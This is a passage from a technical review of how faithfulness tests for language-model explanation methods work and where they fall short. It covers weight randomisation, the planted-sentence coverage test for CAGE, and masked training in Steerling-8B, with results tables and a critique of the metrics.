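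The way some methods calculate their scores determines how they respond to the test. Integrated Gradients' scores must change if the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline changes. LIME and SHAP scores respond when the model's outputs change. Attention always fails one version of the test, because randomising only the output layer changes the predictions but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Sixt and colleagues found that explanations of image classifiers did not depend on the later layers, which suggests that LRP could also fail.

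The untrained models of Atanasova and colleagues provide a related test on text. Random weights reduced agreement with people to about chance for BERT, but not always for the LSTM. These are the agreement scores for plain gradients with the L2 norm:

| Model and dataset | Trained | Random weights | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.615 | 0.255 | 0.297 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.188 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
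| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.502 | 0.410 | 0.297 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.079 |

The untrained LSTM already had more than half of the trained LSTM's lead over random scores on e-SNLI, and nearly all of it on film reviews. The architecture may produce larger gradients at certain positions in a text, and annotators may happen to mark more words there. Training also added little on film reviews because the LSTM learned little from them, reaching an F1 score of only 0.567.

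Passing a weight-randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the model's weights would pass, because its explanations would change whenever the weights did, but those explanations would be meaningless.

### Planted sentences in maths problems

When a model writes out its reasoning, it is harder to choose which words to explain, because the final answer may depend on the prompt only through intermediate sentences the model wrote. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a way to trace this influence that works with any attribution method.

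Suppose an answer gets 20 percent of its influence directly from sentence 1 of the prompt and 80 percent from an intermediate result, which depends equally on sentences 1 and 2. Counting only direct influence gives sentence 1 a score of 0.2 and sentence 2 a score of 0. CAGE also counts influence through the intermediate result, so sentence 1 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and sentence 2 gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To keep these sums stable, CAGE makes the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1 and sets negative scores to 0, so it can't represent a sentence that counted against the answer.

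To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. An explanation of the answer should spread its scores over the original sentences and leave out the inserted ones. Their measure, attribution coverage, is the fraction of original sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total score. With four original sentences, an equal share is 0.25, so each should receive between 0.125 and 0.375 of the total.

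| Method | Llama 3, 3B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen 3, 4B | Qwen 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, direct influence | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated Gradients with CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time, direct influence | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time, with CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

The measure is seriously flawed because it gives a perfect result to an explanation that scores every sentence the same, including the planted ones. With four original and three planted sentences, each gets one seventh, or 0.143, which is inside the accepted range. The same is true whenever the planted sentences don't outnumber the original ones. An explanation that fails to separate relevant from irrelevant sentences therefore beats every method in the table. Counting the share of the score that falls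 on planted sentences would fix this.

The test also assumes that the model used every original sentence. A model can solve a problem while ignoring part of it, and a faithful explanation would then get a lower score for leaving that part out.

Walker and Ewetz also ran deletion tests, in which they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved on direct influence in all 80 comparisons in their main tables, by an average of 16 percent on the maths problems and 11 percent on two other datasets. These results are stronger evidence for following intermediate steps than the coverage scores are.

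The deletion and coverage tests rank the underlying methods differently. For the larger Qwen model, Integrated Gradients had more than twice the coverage of sentence replacement (0.582 against 0.230), but a slightly worse area under the deletion curve (0.204 against 0.195, where lower is better). Sentence replacement has an advantage in the deletion test because its scores come from making the same kind of change, one sentence at a time.

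### Training the model to handle missing words

One remedy is to train the model on inputs with gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) treats a test as valid only if the model's training covered the changes the test makes. By this standard, replacing words with zeros or arbitrary masks isn't a valid test for most existing models, even if researchers carefully control the number of words.

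The paper comes from Guide Labs, which built its own model, Steerling-8B, to meet the requirement. During training, software hides tokens behind a mask and the model learns to reconstruct them. The share of hidden tokens varies from none to all, so texts with gaps are a normal input. The score of a token is then the change in the output's logit when the mask replaces it:

αᵢ = logit(whole text) − logit(text with token i masked)

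Guide Labs stands to gain from presenting ordinary models as unsuitable for explanation, but it acknowledges that Madsen and colleagues had already used masking during fine-tuning for the same purpose. Fine-tuning is more practical for someone with a BERT sentiment classifier. They could mask random words in the training reviews, then run the deletion tests. The explanations would apply to this new classifier, not to the one trained on complete reviews.

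A mask in such a model means "unknown word" more than "no word". If someone masks "fantastic" in "a fantastic, fascinating and delightful film", the model can predict from the other adjectives that the masked word was probably praise, and its output may barely change. Treating the word as unknown is close to how Lundberg and Lee define an absent word for SHAP, but it differs from testing how the model would respond to a review that never contained the word.

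The joint effects of words remain a problem even when the changes to the input are valid. Even if the figures for "not bad" came from a model trained with masks, the scores from masking one word at a time would predict the effect of masking either word alone but not both together, while SHAP's scores would predict the effect of masking both together but not either one alone. Which set counts as faithful therefore depends on whether the test masks one word or two.
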